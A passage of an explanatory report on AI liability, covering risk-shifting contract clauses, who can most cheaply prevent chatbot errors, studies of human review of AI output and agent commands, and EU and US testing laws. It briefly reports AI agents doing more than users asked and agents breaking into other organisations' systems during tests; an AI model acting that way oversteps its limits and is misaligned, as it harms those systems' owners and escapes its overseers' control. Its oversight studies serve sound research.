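| A court voids the travellers' cap | $0 | $1.7m | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| A court voids that cap, and refunds count as an excluded kind of damage between the companies | $0 | $2m | $0 | $0 |
| The travellers sue the developer and win, and each business customer owes an uncapped indemnity | $0 | $2m | $0 | $0 |

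In the top row, the travel company pays the travellers $250,000 and recovers all of it from the software firm, which recovers $60,000 from the developer. The travellers bear most of the loss. If a court voids the cap on what they can recover, the travel company bears most of it, because it can pass on only $300,000. The developer never pays more than 3% of the total. If the last contract had a disclaimer like Anthropic's, the developer would probably pay nothing, because it wouldn't have promised accurate outputs and so wouldn't have broken the contract.

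Whether this is a good result depends on what went wrong. If the travel company never tested the chatbot on its own refund rule, it was in the best position to prevent the harm, and it makes sense for the company to bear most of the loss. But if the developer released an update that made the model ignore documents it had been given, the figures would be the same, because the caps depend on what each customer paid, not on who could have prevented the harm.

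The figures also depend on everyone being able to pay. If the travel company had only $500,000 and no insurance, the travellers could still lose up to $1.2m, even if a court voided their cap and all of the $300,000 from the software firm went to them.

### When moving the risk makes sense

Putting a risk on the customer can be efficient, especially if the customer controls how the product is used. Suppose a developer has 100 business customers. Ninety use its model to brainstorm, which causes $1,000 of harm a year each. The other ten use it to answer refund questions, which causes $30,000 each. If the developer has to pay for this harm and can't tell the customers apart, it must add $3,900 a year to each customer's fee, so the brainstormers subsidise the rest. Worse, a business that answers refund questions could prevent its $30,000 of harm by spending $9,000 a year on tests and repairs,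 but it has no reason to while the developer pays. If the risk moves to the customers, each of the ten spends the $9,000, and society saves $210,000 a year.

This reasoning needs customers who understand the risk, a price that reflects who carries it, and harm that customers can do something about. It fails when the fault is in the model. Suppose the developer could remove the $30,000 of harm at each of the ten businesses by spending $100,000 on a repair. The repair is worthwhile because it prevents $300,000 of harm, but a developer that has disclaimed all liability will make it only if customers can see the improvement and will pay for it. Capped liability may not be enough either. If the cap for each business is the $6,000 it pays a year, the developer risks $60,000 in total, which is less than the $100,000 repair, so it saves money by leaving the fault in place. A low cap therefore affects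 testing in much the same way as having too few assets to pay for the harm, except that the company has chosen the cap.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (September 2026) suggests a compromise for vendors that use AI to produce work such as code or reports. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the specification and testing the work properly. The customer would be responsible for the data it supplied, changes it made, and decisions it took without an agreed human review. For example, the vendor would be liable for a security hole in code it delivered, while the customer would be liable for problems caused by altering the code without retesting it. Ordinary defects would stay under the general liability cap, with separate or higher caps for risks such as data protection. The law firm reports that sophisticated customers increasingly ask for testing obligations and measurable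 accuracy standards, though the market has not settled on one approach.

A company with lawyers can bargain like this, but a consumer can't, and almost no consumers read the terms. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to them. That is too few to protect everyone else by making providers that want the readers' business offer better terms to all. If each user pays $240 a year and every reader walks away, the provider loses about 48 cents per user, so it gains by keeping any clause that saves it more than that. The readers would also have trouble finding a better offer, since nearly every product in the study limits warranties.

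Some limit on liability in consumer terms may still be justified. A person might stake $1m on advice from a free chatbot, and the provider would have no way of knowing. Without a cap, the provider would have to recover such losses from its other users or stop offering the service for free. That could justify a cap, but it hardly justifies a waiver of every negligence claim, and it doesn't justify making users indemnify the provider for harm they could not have foreseen.

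### Which clauses would hold up in court?

According to Newman and Sawicki, US courts generally treat online terms as contracts and almost always uphold class-action waivers that come with an arbitration clause. They usually enforce warranty disclaimers and caps on damages. They also increasingly enforce negligence waivers, unless the waiver is unconscionable (so unfair that a court refuses to apply it), which is hard to prove.

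Courts are less certain to enforce other clauses. They generally let businesses exclude indirect damages in contracts with each other, but the law on consumer contracts is unsettled. Some AI providers disclaim all liability, which seems to go further than anything earlier studies found, and it is unclear whether courts will accept it. Some state courts might also refuse to enforce the broad user indemnities. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that an arbitration agreement did not bind a customer because the company could change the terms whenever it liked. Most US courts allow such changes, though, especially if the company has to give some notice.

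None of these clauses directly binds someone who never accepted them. The traveller's friend could still sue, though the case might be hard to prove.

Consumers in the EU have more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a consumer's rights when a service performs badly, let the supplier change the service without a valid reason, or let the supplier alone decide whether the service meets the contract. Pandit and colleagues match several of the listed terms to the AI services.

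Pandit and colleagues rightly call the clauses mostly "potentially unfair", because a term on the list is not automatically invalid and a provider might have a good reason to change its model without notice, such as closing a security hole. Their firmest conclusion is that DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived, is unfair. The other five services acknowledged the consumer's local law.

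Many providers add that a clause applies only as far as the law allows. This makes the clause more accurate but not much more useful, because a consumer would need a lawyer to find out how much of it applies to her. The travel agency can't rely on the directive, because it protects only consumers. In the chain of three contracts, EU law might therefore remove the travellers' cap but leave the other two in place, in which case the travel company would lose $1.7m.

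Some clauses also affect who has to explain what happened. The terms for 13 of the 86 products require the parties to keep disputes confidential. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Newman and Sawicki point out that the terms prevent some disputes altogether and send others to confidential arbitration. This gives courts fewer chances to work out how existing rules apply to AI, and legislators less warning when those rules fail. A provider that loses in arbitration could pay in full without publicly explaining its testing.

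### Should the law void or punish these clauses?

Newman and Sawicki don't expect better disclosure to help. They cite an experiment in which showing people unenforceable terms made them more likely to believe the terms were binding. They propose that legislators void the most one-sided clauses, starting with the indemnities that expose ordinary users to copyright claims. A bill that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in July 2025 would void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, but only for a new kind of claim over the misuse of data.

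Voiding one or two clauses may achieve little, because the rest can still make it not worth suing. Suppose a class action by the 2,500 travellers would cost $500,000. Without any of the clauses, they would sue, because they could recover $2m. If the law voids only the class waiver, the $100 cap limits them to $250,000 in total, so the case isn't worth bringing. If the law voids only the cap, each traveller has to pursue $800 alone, which is worthwhile only if a small-claims court is available and cheap.

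Even a void clause can discourage people who don't know that it is void. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, yet employers there kept including them in contracts. Research has found that these agreements influence workers even where they are unenforceable. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalties for companies that keep using banned clauses, particularly several at once. These could be fines, a presumption that the company is liable, or both.

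Penalties are easier to defend when a statute clearly bans a clause than when the clause's status is uncertain. Courts haven't yet decided how far many AI terms are valid, and fining companies that guess wrong could lead careful ones to drop reasonable limits while careless ones carry on. A ban on user indemnities would also need an exception for deliberate misuse. Newman and Sawicki accept that it may be unfair to make a provider pay when a user has intentionally bypassed its safeguards against infringement.

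Another objection is that if providers have to carry more risk, some will charge more or withdraw free versions, and people who use a chatbot only for harmless things will pay for losses they never cause. This objection is weaker where the provider could prevent the harm cheaply, because it can avoid most of the new cost by testing more. Neither study measures how large these effects would be, or how many valid claims the current terms have stopped.

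Removing a clause that bars negligence claims lets a traveller sue, but proving the claim may still require test records that only the company has.

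## Can users carry the responsibility they are given?

All six AI services that Pandit and colleagues studied make users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules. But this responsibility doesn't give users the knowledge or time to prevent harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, now called the least-cost avoider. That party will prevent the harm whenever doing so costs less than paying for the harm, so society gets the cheapest prevention available.

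Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in 1972 by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That version suits AI better, because a user who could prevent a harm in seconds may have no reason to suspect it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Liability deters deliberate misuse only when users expect to be caught and made to pay. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write fake refund emails could prevent the harm at no cost by not sending them, but if the police can't find the fraudster, the developer may be the cheapest avoider the law can reach. A filter that costs £200,000 a year and stops £1m of fraud is worth running, even though the fraudster deserves the blame.

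A careless prompt is different because the user and the company running the chatbot can both help prevent the error. Suppose a traveller with two bookings asks a travel agency's chatbot whether she can cancel "my trip", and it gives her the right rule for the wrong booking. She could have typed the booking number in ten seconds, but she may not know that the chatbot needs it. The agency can find this out from its records, so the easiest way to prevent the error is for the agency to make the chatbot ask for the number and for the traveller to enter it correctly. If she is asked and types the wrong number, it is reasonable for her to bear the loss.

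When a false answer is plausible, the agency can usually prevent the harm at lower cost than travellers can. In the earlier example, the chatbot misstated the refund rule in 1% of 20,000 answers a year, which cost travellers £30,000. The agency could find and fix the fault for £9,000. Travellers could look up the rule themselves, but they can't tell which answers are wrong, so they would have to check every one. If each check takes five minutes and travellers' time is worth £15 an hour, the checks would cost £25,000 a year.

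The answer changes for a traveller with an unusually large amount at stake. Someone about to cancel a £20,000 group trip faces an expected loss of £200 from the same 1% error rate, and a check costs her £1.25. Only she knows how much she could lose. So the user may be the cheapest avoider of a rare large loss, even if the agency is the cheapest avoider of many small ones.

The last case is an agent that acts faster than anyone can review its actions. If a coding agent runs 2,000 commands overnight and a person needs 20 seconds to read each one, the review takes about 11 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and warns that repeated approval requests can lead people to approve them by reflex.

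Users can still do useful work before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. The agent's speed doesn't affect the first two steps. But good limits may not be enough, because some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than the user had asked. Individual actions therefore have to be checked too, and at the speed agents work, software supplied by the developer or deployer probably has to do it.

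### How many errors do people catch?

The calculation for the refund rule assumed that a traveller who checks always finds the error. If people find only a share *d* of the errors they look for, the cost of each error they catch is

$$\frac{c}{e \times d}$$

where *c* is the cost of one check and *e* is the share of answers that are wrong. With perfect checking, it costs £125 to catch one false refund answer. Such an answer does £150 of harm on average. If travellers caught fewer than about 83% of the errors, checking would cost more than it saved.

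In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, and each screen showed the original table and the rules for reading it. Participants caught 82% of slips such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules to detect. A misstated refund rule is probably closer to the second kind, and at a 31% detection rate, each error caught would cost about £400.

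The same experiment offered half of the participants a bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. It was only £0.75, so this is weak evidence about what people would do with £900 at stake. Still, the result fits the idea that a financial incentive can't help people find an error they don't know how to recognise. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

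### Do warnings and required review help?

A general warning costs the provider almost nothing. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After each student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. Because the cases had no clearly wrong answer, the study measured how readily students took advice, not how well they caught errors. Students rarely changed their diagnoses even without the warning, which left less room for it to lower the rate. The estimate is also imprecise, so the warning could still have a fairly large effect in either direction.

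Other wording sometimes works better. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing reminder to verify the AI's advice as part of a 400-person experiment. On logic questions, people who had disagreed with bad advice ignored it 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without. Their final accuracy didn't differ significantly, and the reminder didn't clearly improve their use of advice when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. In a review of such studies, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Sources that make an answer easier to check, and descriptions of where a system tends to fail, looked more promising.

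Required review goes further than a warning, because nothing happens until a person approves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent and were asked to approve its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

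By Anthropic's counts, the automatic check stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human approval added very little. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and a reviewer who costs £30 an hour spends 20 seconds on each command, catching one dangerous command costs about £1,200 in reviewer time at a 13.6% catch rate and about £3,300 at 5%.

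The company ran this study on its own product, in support of a change it was about to make. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. Real users approve 97% of these requests, but that alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more telling because it suggests that people are willing to scrutinise one substantial decision but not many small ones.

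Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

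In a later trial of similar design, doctors did better when they had a clue about which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the scores of three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. A doctor can't produce such a clue alone, so the developer or the hospital has to build it.

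Better presentation doesn't always lead to better review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the last, 12 people used a new display to check the work of a web-browsing agent. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The numbers are uncertain with only 12 people, but a deployer that judged the display by users' confidence could easily overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

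### Three accounts of misplaced responsibility

If people catch so few errors, blaming them for the ones they miss can be unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

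One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Elish, quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), writes that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, which left the pilot as the only possible malfunction. Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", and note that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. Hindsight makes this worse because, as *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, investigators tend to look for what an operator did wrong instead of asking what made sense at the time.

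Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning blame when many people in an organisation contribute to a product. Programmers, managers, suppliers and customers each make part of the decision, and the person whose work directly caused a fault may not have had authority over it. Nissenbaum used the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She did not think this difficulty excused anyone, and her proposed remedies included clear standards of care and strict liability for makers of consumer software.

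Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it can be unjust to hold either the maker or the operator of a learning machine responsible for what it does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and foresee its behavior. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

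The three accounts assign responsibility differently in the same case. *Unsafe at any AUC* mentions a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take, and a nurse who is blamed for not noticing. Suppose the hospital had asked her to approve 200 recommendations in a shift. On Elish's account, someone other than the nurse is responsible, and the hospital should look at how it designed her job. On Nissenbaum's account, an investigator should look at the developer, the firm that adapted the model, the manager who bought it and whoever chose the number 200, because each may deserve part of the blame. Matthias's argument implies that nobody is to blame if nobody could have foreseen the recommendation.

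A hospital that accepts Elish's account would give the nurse fewer recommendations and more authority to stop the system. One that accepts Nissenbaum's would record who decided what. Matthias's account gives the hospital a reason not to use the chatbot at all, and perhaps gives a careless developer an excuse.

### Is there really a gap?

The obvious reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance of it. A developer can't know which patient will get the wrong recommendation, but testing can show that one recommendation in a hundred is wrong. If the developer releases the system anyway, or never runs the test, it has made a choice that others can judge. On this view, many supposed responsibility gaps are cases of ordinary negligence.

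Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap, if one appears, will result from human choices and not from the complexity of the technology. People decide which systems to release and what duties come with them, so they can also decide not to release a system that nobody will answer for. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that the gap exists, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology as it always has to unfamiliar situations.

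These replies work well against the claim that there is a general gap, but they may not cover every case. If a developer tested as carefully as anyone could and the chatbot still failed in a way no expert had imagined, it would be hard to blame the developer and harder to blame the nurse. Even if no one is to blame, the patient could still receive compensation and an explanation, since the law can require both from someone who wasn't at fault. Matthias and the critics disagree mainly about moral blame.

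In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw an AI system that left them six, four, two or only one possible intervention. They assigned the developer about the same amount of responsibility however few options they had. A company that restricts what its human overseers can do may therefore not attract more blame.

### The case for holding users responsible

Users nevertheless choose what a model's output is used for, which no developer can control. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse or a poisoner. Users also know context that a developer can't tell, such as that a traveller's friend paid for half of the trip, or that a piece of code runs a hospital rather than a hobby website.

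Users may also disable the safeguards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. It seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for harm that a safeguard would have prevented if the user had left it on, though some of these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request included no explanation of what the action would do, so even a careful user might have approved it.

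Experiments may also underrate users who know and care about their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at 13 studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily. In seven of them, experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs. Four of those seven found no automation bias, and the other three found much weaker evidence of it than studies with paid online participants. In another trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became more accurate overall with AI help, and their accuracy fell after seeing its advice in only 0.6% of readings. That percentage includes the many readings in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often the pathologists caught its mistakes. The doctors in Pakistan were professionals too,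 though they worked on written cases rather than their own patients.

The economic argument is that full developer liability could make users careless. If the travel agency refunds every loss, a traveller has no financial reason to check the terms before cancelling a £20,000 trip. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, operators often stopped checking when the developer became liable. This effect is limited where money can't make up for the harm, such as when a patient is given the wrong drug, because users then have a reason to be careful even if they expect full compensation.

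### When both sides need a reason to be careful

The least-cost avoider principle can mislead if it makes people look for a single party, because the cheapest plan often needs care from two. Suppose a traveller will lose £1,000 if a travel agency's chatbot misleads her. For £18 a booking, the agency can test the chatbot more and mark doubtful answers. For £12 worth of her time, the traveller can check the marked answers. The chance of a loss is 10% if neither takes care, 6% if only the agency does, 7% if only the traveller does and 4% if both do. Care by both has the lowest total cost, £70, made up of £30 spent on care and £40 of expected loss.

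| Who pays for the loss | Is the agency careful? | Is the traveller careful? | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the traveller | No | Yes | £82 |
| Always the agency | Yes | No | £78 |
| Half each | Only one of them is | Only one of them is | £78 or £82 |
| The agency, unless the traveller was careless | Yes | Yes | £70 |
| The traveller, unless the agency was careless | Yes | Yes | £70 |

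Splitting the loss equally doesn't work here because each party would lose money by taking care when the other is already careful. If the traveller is careful, the agency's care prevents another £30 of harm, but the agency would spend £18 to save only its half, £15. If the agency is careful, the traveller would spend £12 to save £10.

The last two rules work because either party can avoid paying by taking care, and the party that still has to pay gets the full benefit of its own care. They differ only in who bears the remaining £40. If the traveller is poor and the agency can spread the cost over thousands of bookings, that is a good reason to prefer the first of the two.

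Both rules depend on what counts as careless. If a court expected the traveller to recognise every false answer, she would almost always fail, and the fourth row of the table would become the same as the first. The experiments suggest a more modest duty for users, who can reasonably be expected to give correct facts when asked, respond to a specific warning, leave important safeguards on and take more care when unusually large sums or someone's health are at stake. Most people cannot be expected to catch a dangerous command after approving 50 harmless ones.

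Users who could harm somebody else need a different incentive, because they don't suffer the loss themselves. A traveller who cancels a trip her friend paid for may be less cautious with her friend's £450 than with her own money. Making her partly liable to her friend would give her a reason to check, but the agency would lose its reason to test if her liability replaced its own.

An employer that relies on human review also has to make good review possible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says this requires reviewers who want to do the job well, benefit from doing it well and are competent to do it. It recommends that reviewers work in shifts and have no stake in approving the output. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Before telling its nurses that they are responsible for catching bad recommendations, a hospital could use this method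 to find out whether they catch 90% of them or 14%.

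## What testing does the law require of each party before use?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary. A hospital that plants errors to see whether its nurses catch them, for example, usually does so by choice. Bengio and colleagues also found that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act of 2024 has rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, lending or medical devices, and separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers. Colorado's new law applies to tools that influence who gets a job, a loan or a home.

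| Law | Must anyone test? | Published safety policy? | Incident reports? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, the provider | No | Yes | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, the developer | No | Yes | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Only as the developer's own policy provides | Yes | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
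| RAISE Act | Only as the developer's own policy provides | Yes | Yes | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | No | No | No | Starts on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model can therefore be the product's provider. If it also uses the product, it is the deployer too.

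Providers of high-risk systems have most of the duties. Article 9 requires them to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must test the system before release, using measures and thresholds they set in advance. Other articles require them to check their data for bias, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and keep signed test reports. For most uses, including hiring, the provider itself certifies that the system meets the requirements, and no outsider has to check.

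Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26, which does not require them to test a system before using it. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control is suitable. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears dangerous. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess the system's likely effect on people's fundamental rights, but they can do much of that assessment without testing the system.

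### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a travel agency that started using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become its provider and have to test it as a high-risk system.

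The agency would need help, because it didn't build the chatbot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus, lists what the original provider must give it, including technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a developer that doesn't want such customers, but it means that one sentence in the developer's terms can leave the agency with a duty to test and no right to the access it needs.

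Under a separate rule, a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider will get. The omnibus makes breaches of either rule punishable by fines.

### What the omnibus postponed

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties in Articles 9, 25 and 26 therefore don't bind anyone yet.

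A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could go on selling it to private employers without the required tests, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to do them. This gives firms a reason to launch before the rules start. The length of the exemption may depend on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change, which the omnibus does not settle.

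National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up an authority. Those authorities can already act against banned practices, but not against an untested hiring tool.

One ban, in force since 2 December 2026, comes close to a testing duty. It covers AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. A company may not sell a system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The company can hardly know whether an image generator's safeguards are adequate without trying to get around them.

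### Evaluation duties for the most capable models

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

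The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This list limits a developer's freedom to drop a risk from its own policy, as OpenAI did with mass manipulation in 2025. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They then send a report on the risks and tests to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. But signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies, according to the omnibus.

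These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says that about three weeks after enforcement began, the European Commission asked several developers how they were complying, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He says the Commission is also looking into the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised enforcement as too weak. Requesting information after three weeks is a reasonably quick start, but it doesn't yet show whether the AI Office can recognise a poor evaluation.

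### California and New York let developers write the policy

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500m. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

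The law doesn't specify any test, but it holds developers to the testing they promise. A developer that promises ten days of adversarial testing has to do it, but promising "appropriate" testing commits it to very little, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep its framework vague. This approach does let outsiders read the promise and compare it with what the developer did.

New York's RAISE Act will work much like California's law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m for a first violation,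 and from $30m to $3m for later ones. California's maximum is $1m per violation.

Those penalties are small compared with the rewards for speed. In the earlier accident model, the racing developer saved $8m by stopping after 8 units of testing instead of 15. Even if its published framework had promised all 15, a $3m penalty would not have changed its decision, though the fear of bad publicity or a lawsuit might have.

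New York's requirements could become stricter because its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has already gone further. Its new AI safety law requires a yearly independent audit, according to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

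### Colorado replaced assessment with disclosure

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess them every year, and both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it with duties to inform people and keep records.

The new law covers technology that influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. A developer must tell deployers about the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and important updates, and must explain how to use and monitor it. A deployer must tell people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. That person can correct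 wrong data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Neither company has to test anything. The duty to disclose *known* limitations can reward a developer for not testing, as other disclosure duties can, because a developer that never tests its tool on older applicants knows of no fault affecting them that it would have to report. Existing discrimination law may still give both companies a reason to test.

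The reviewer must have training, authority and access to the evidence, and must not simply accept the tool's output. This is a better definition of human review than one that requires only a signature on a form. But the law doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, and the experiments on oversight suggest that even trained people miss many.

### State laws and the federal government

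In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force against state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act as excessive, according to the National Law Review. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act, and in April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first move of this kind against a state AI law. A federal court then paused enforcement of the act.

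An executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes Congress or a court. Colorado's legislature replaced its law with one that drops most of what xAI had objected to, but the pause on enforcement also covers the new law. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), xAI will wait until 28 days after the state attorney general finalizes the rules before seeking an injunction, and the pause will last until 14 days after the court decides on that request. Enforcement therefore can't start until at least six weeks after the rules are final. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the rules, so the law may take effect before anyone can enforce it. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. The Colorado case doesn't affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

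### A travel chatbot and a hiring tool

Suppose the travel agency uses two products built on the same model. One is its own chatbot, which answers questions about refunds. The other is a software firm's hiring tool, which ranks applicants for clerk jobs.

No law in the table requires anyone to ask the chatbot 500 questions about cancellations before launch. In the EU, the developer must test the model for systemic risks if it is powerful enough, and must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the agency only has to make sure that travellers know they are talking to a machine and support its staff in learning about AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover catastrophes, not a £900 loss, and travel isn't on Colorado's list. Seyfarth, a law firm, describes Colorado's separate chatbot law as aimed at general-purpose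 services, so it probably doesn't cover a booking assistant. Even if it did, it wouldn't require accurate refund advice, because its duties concern matters such as children's safety and responses to users in crisis.

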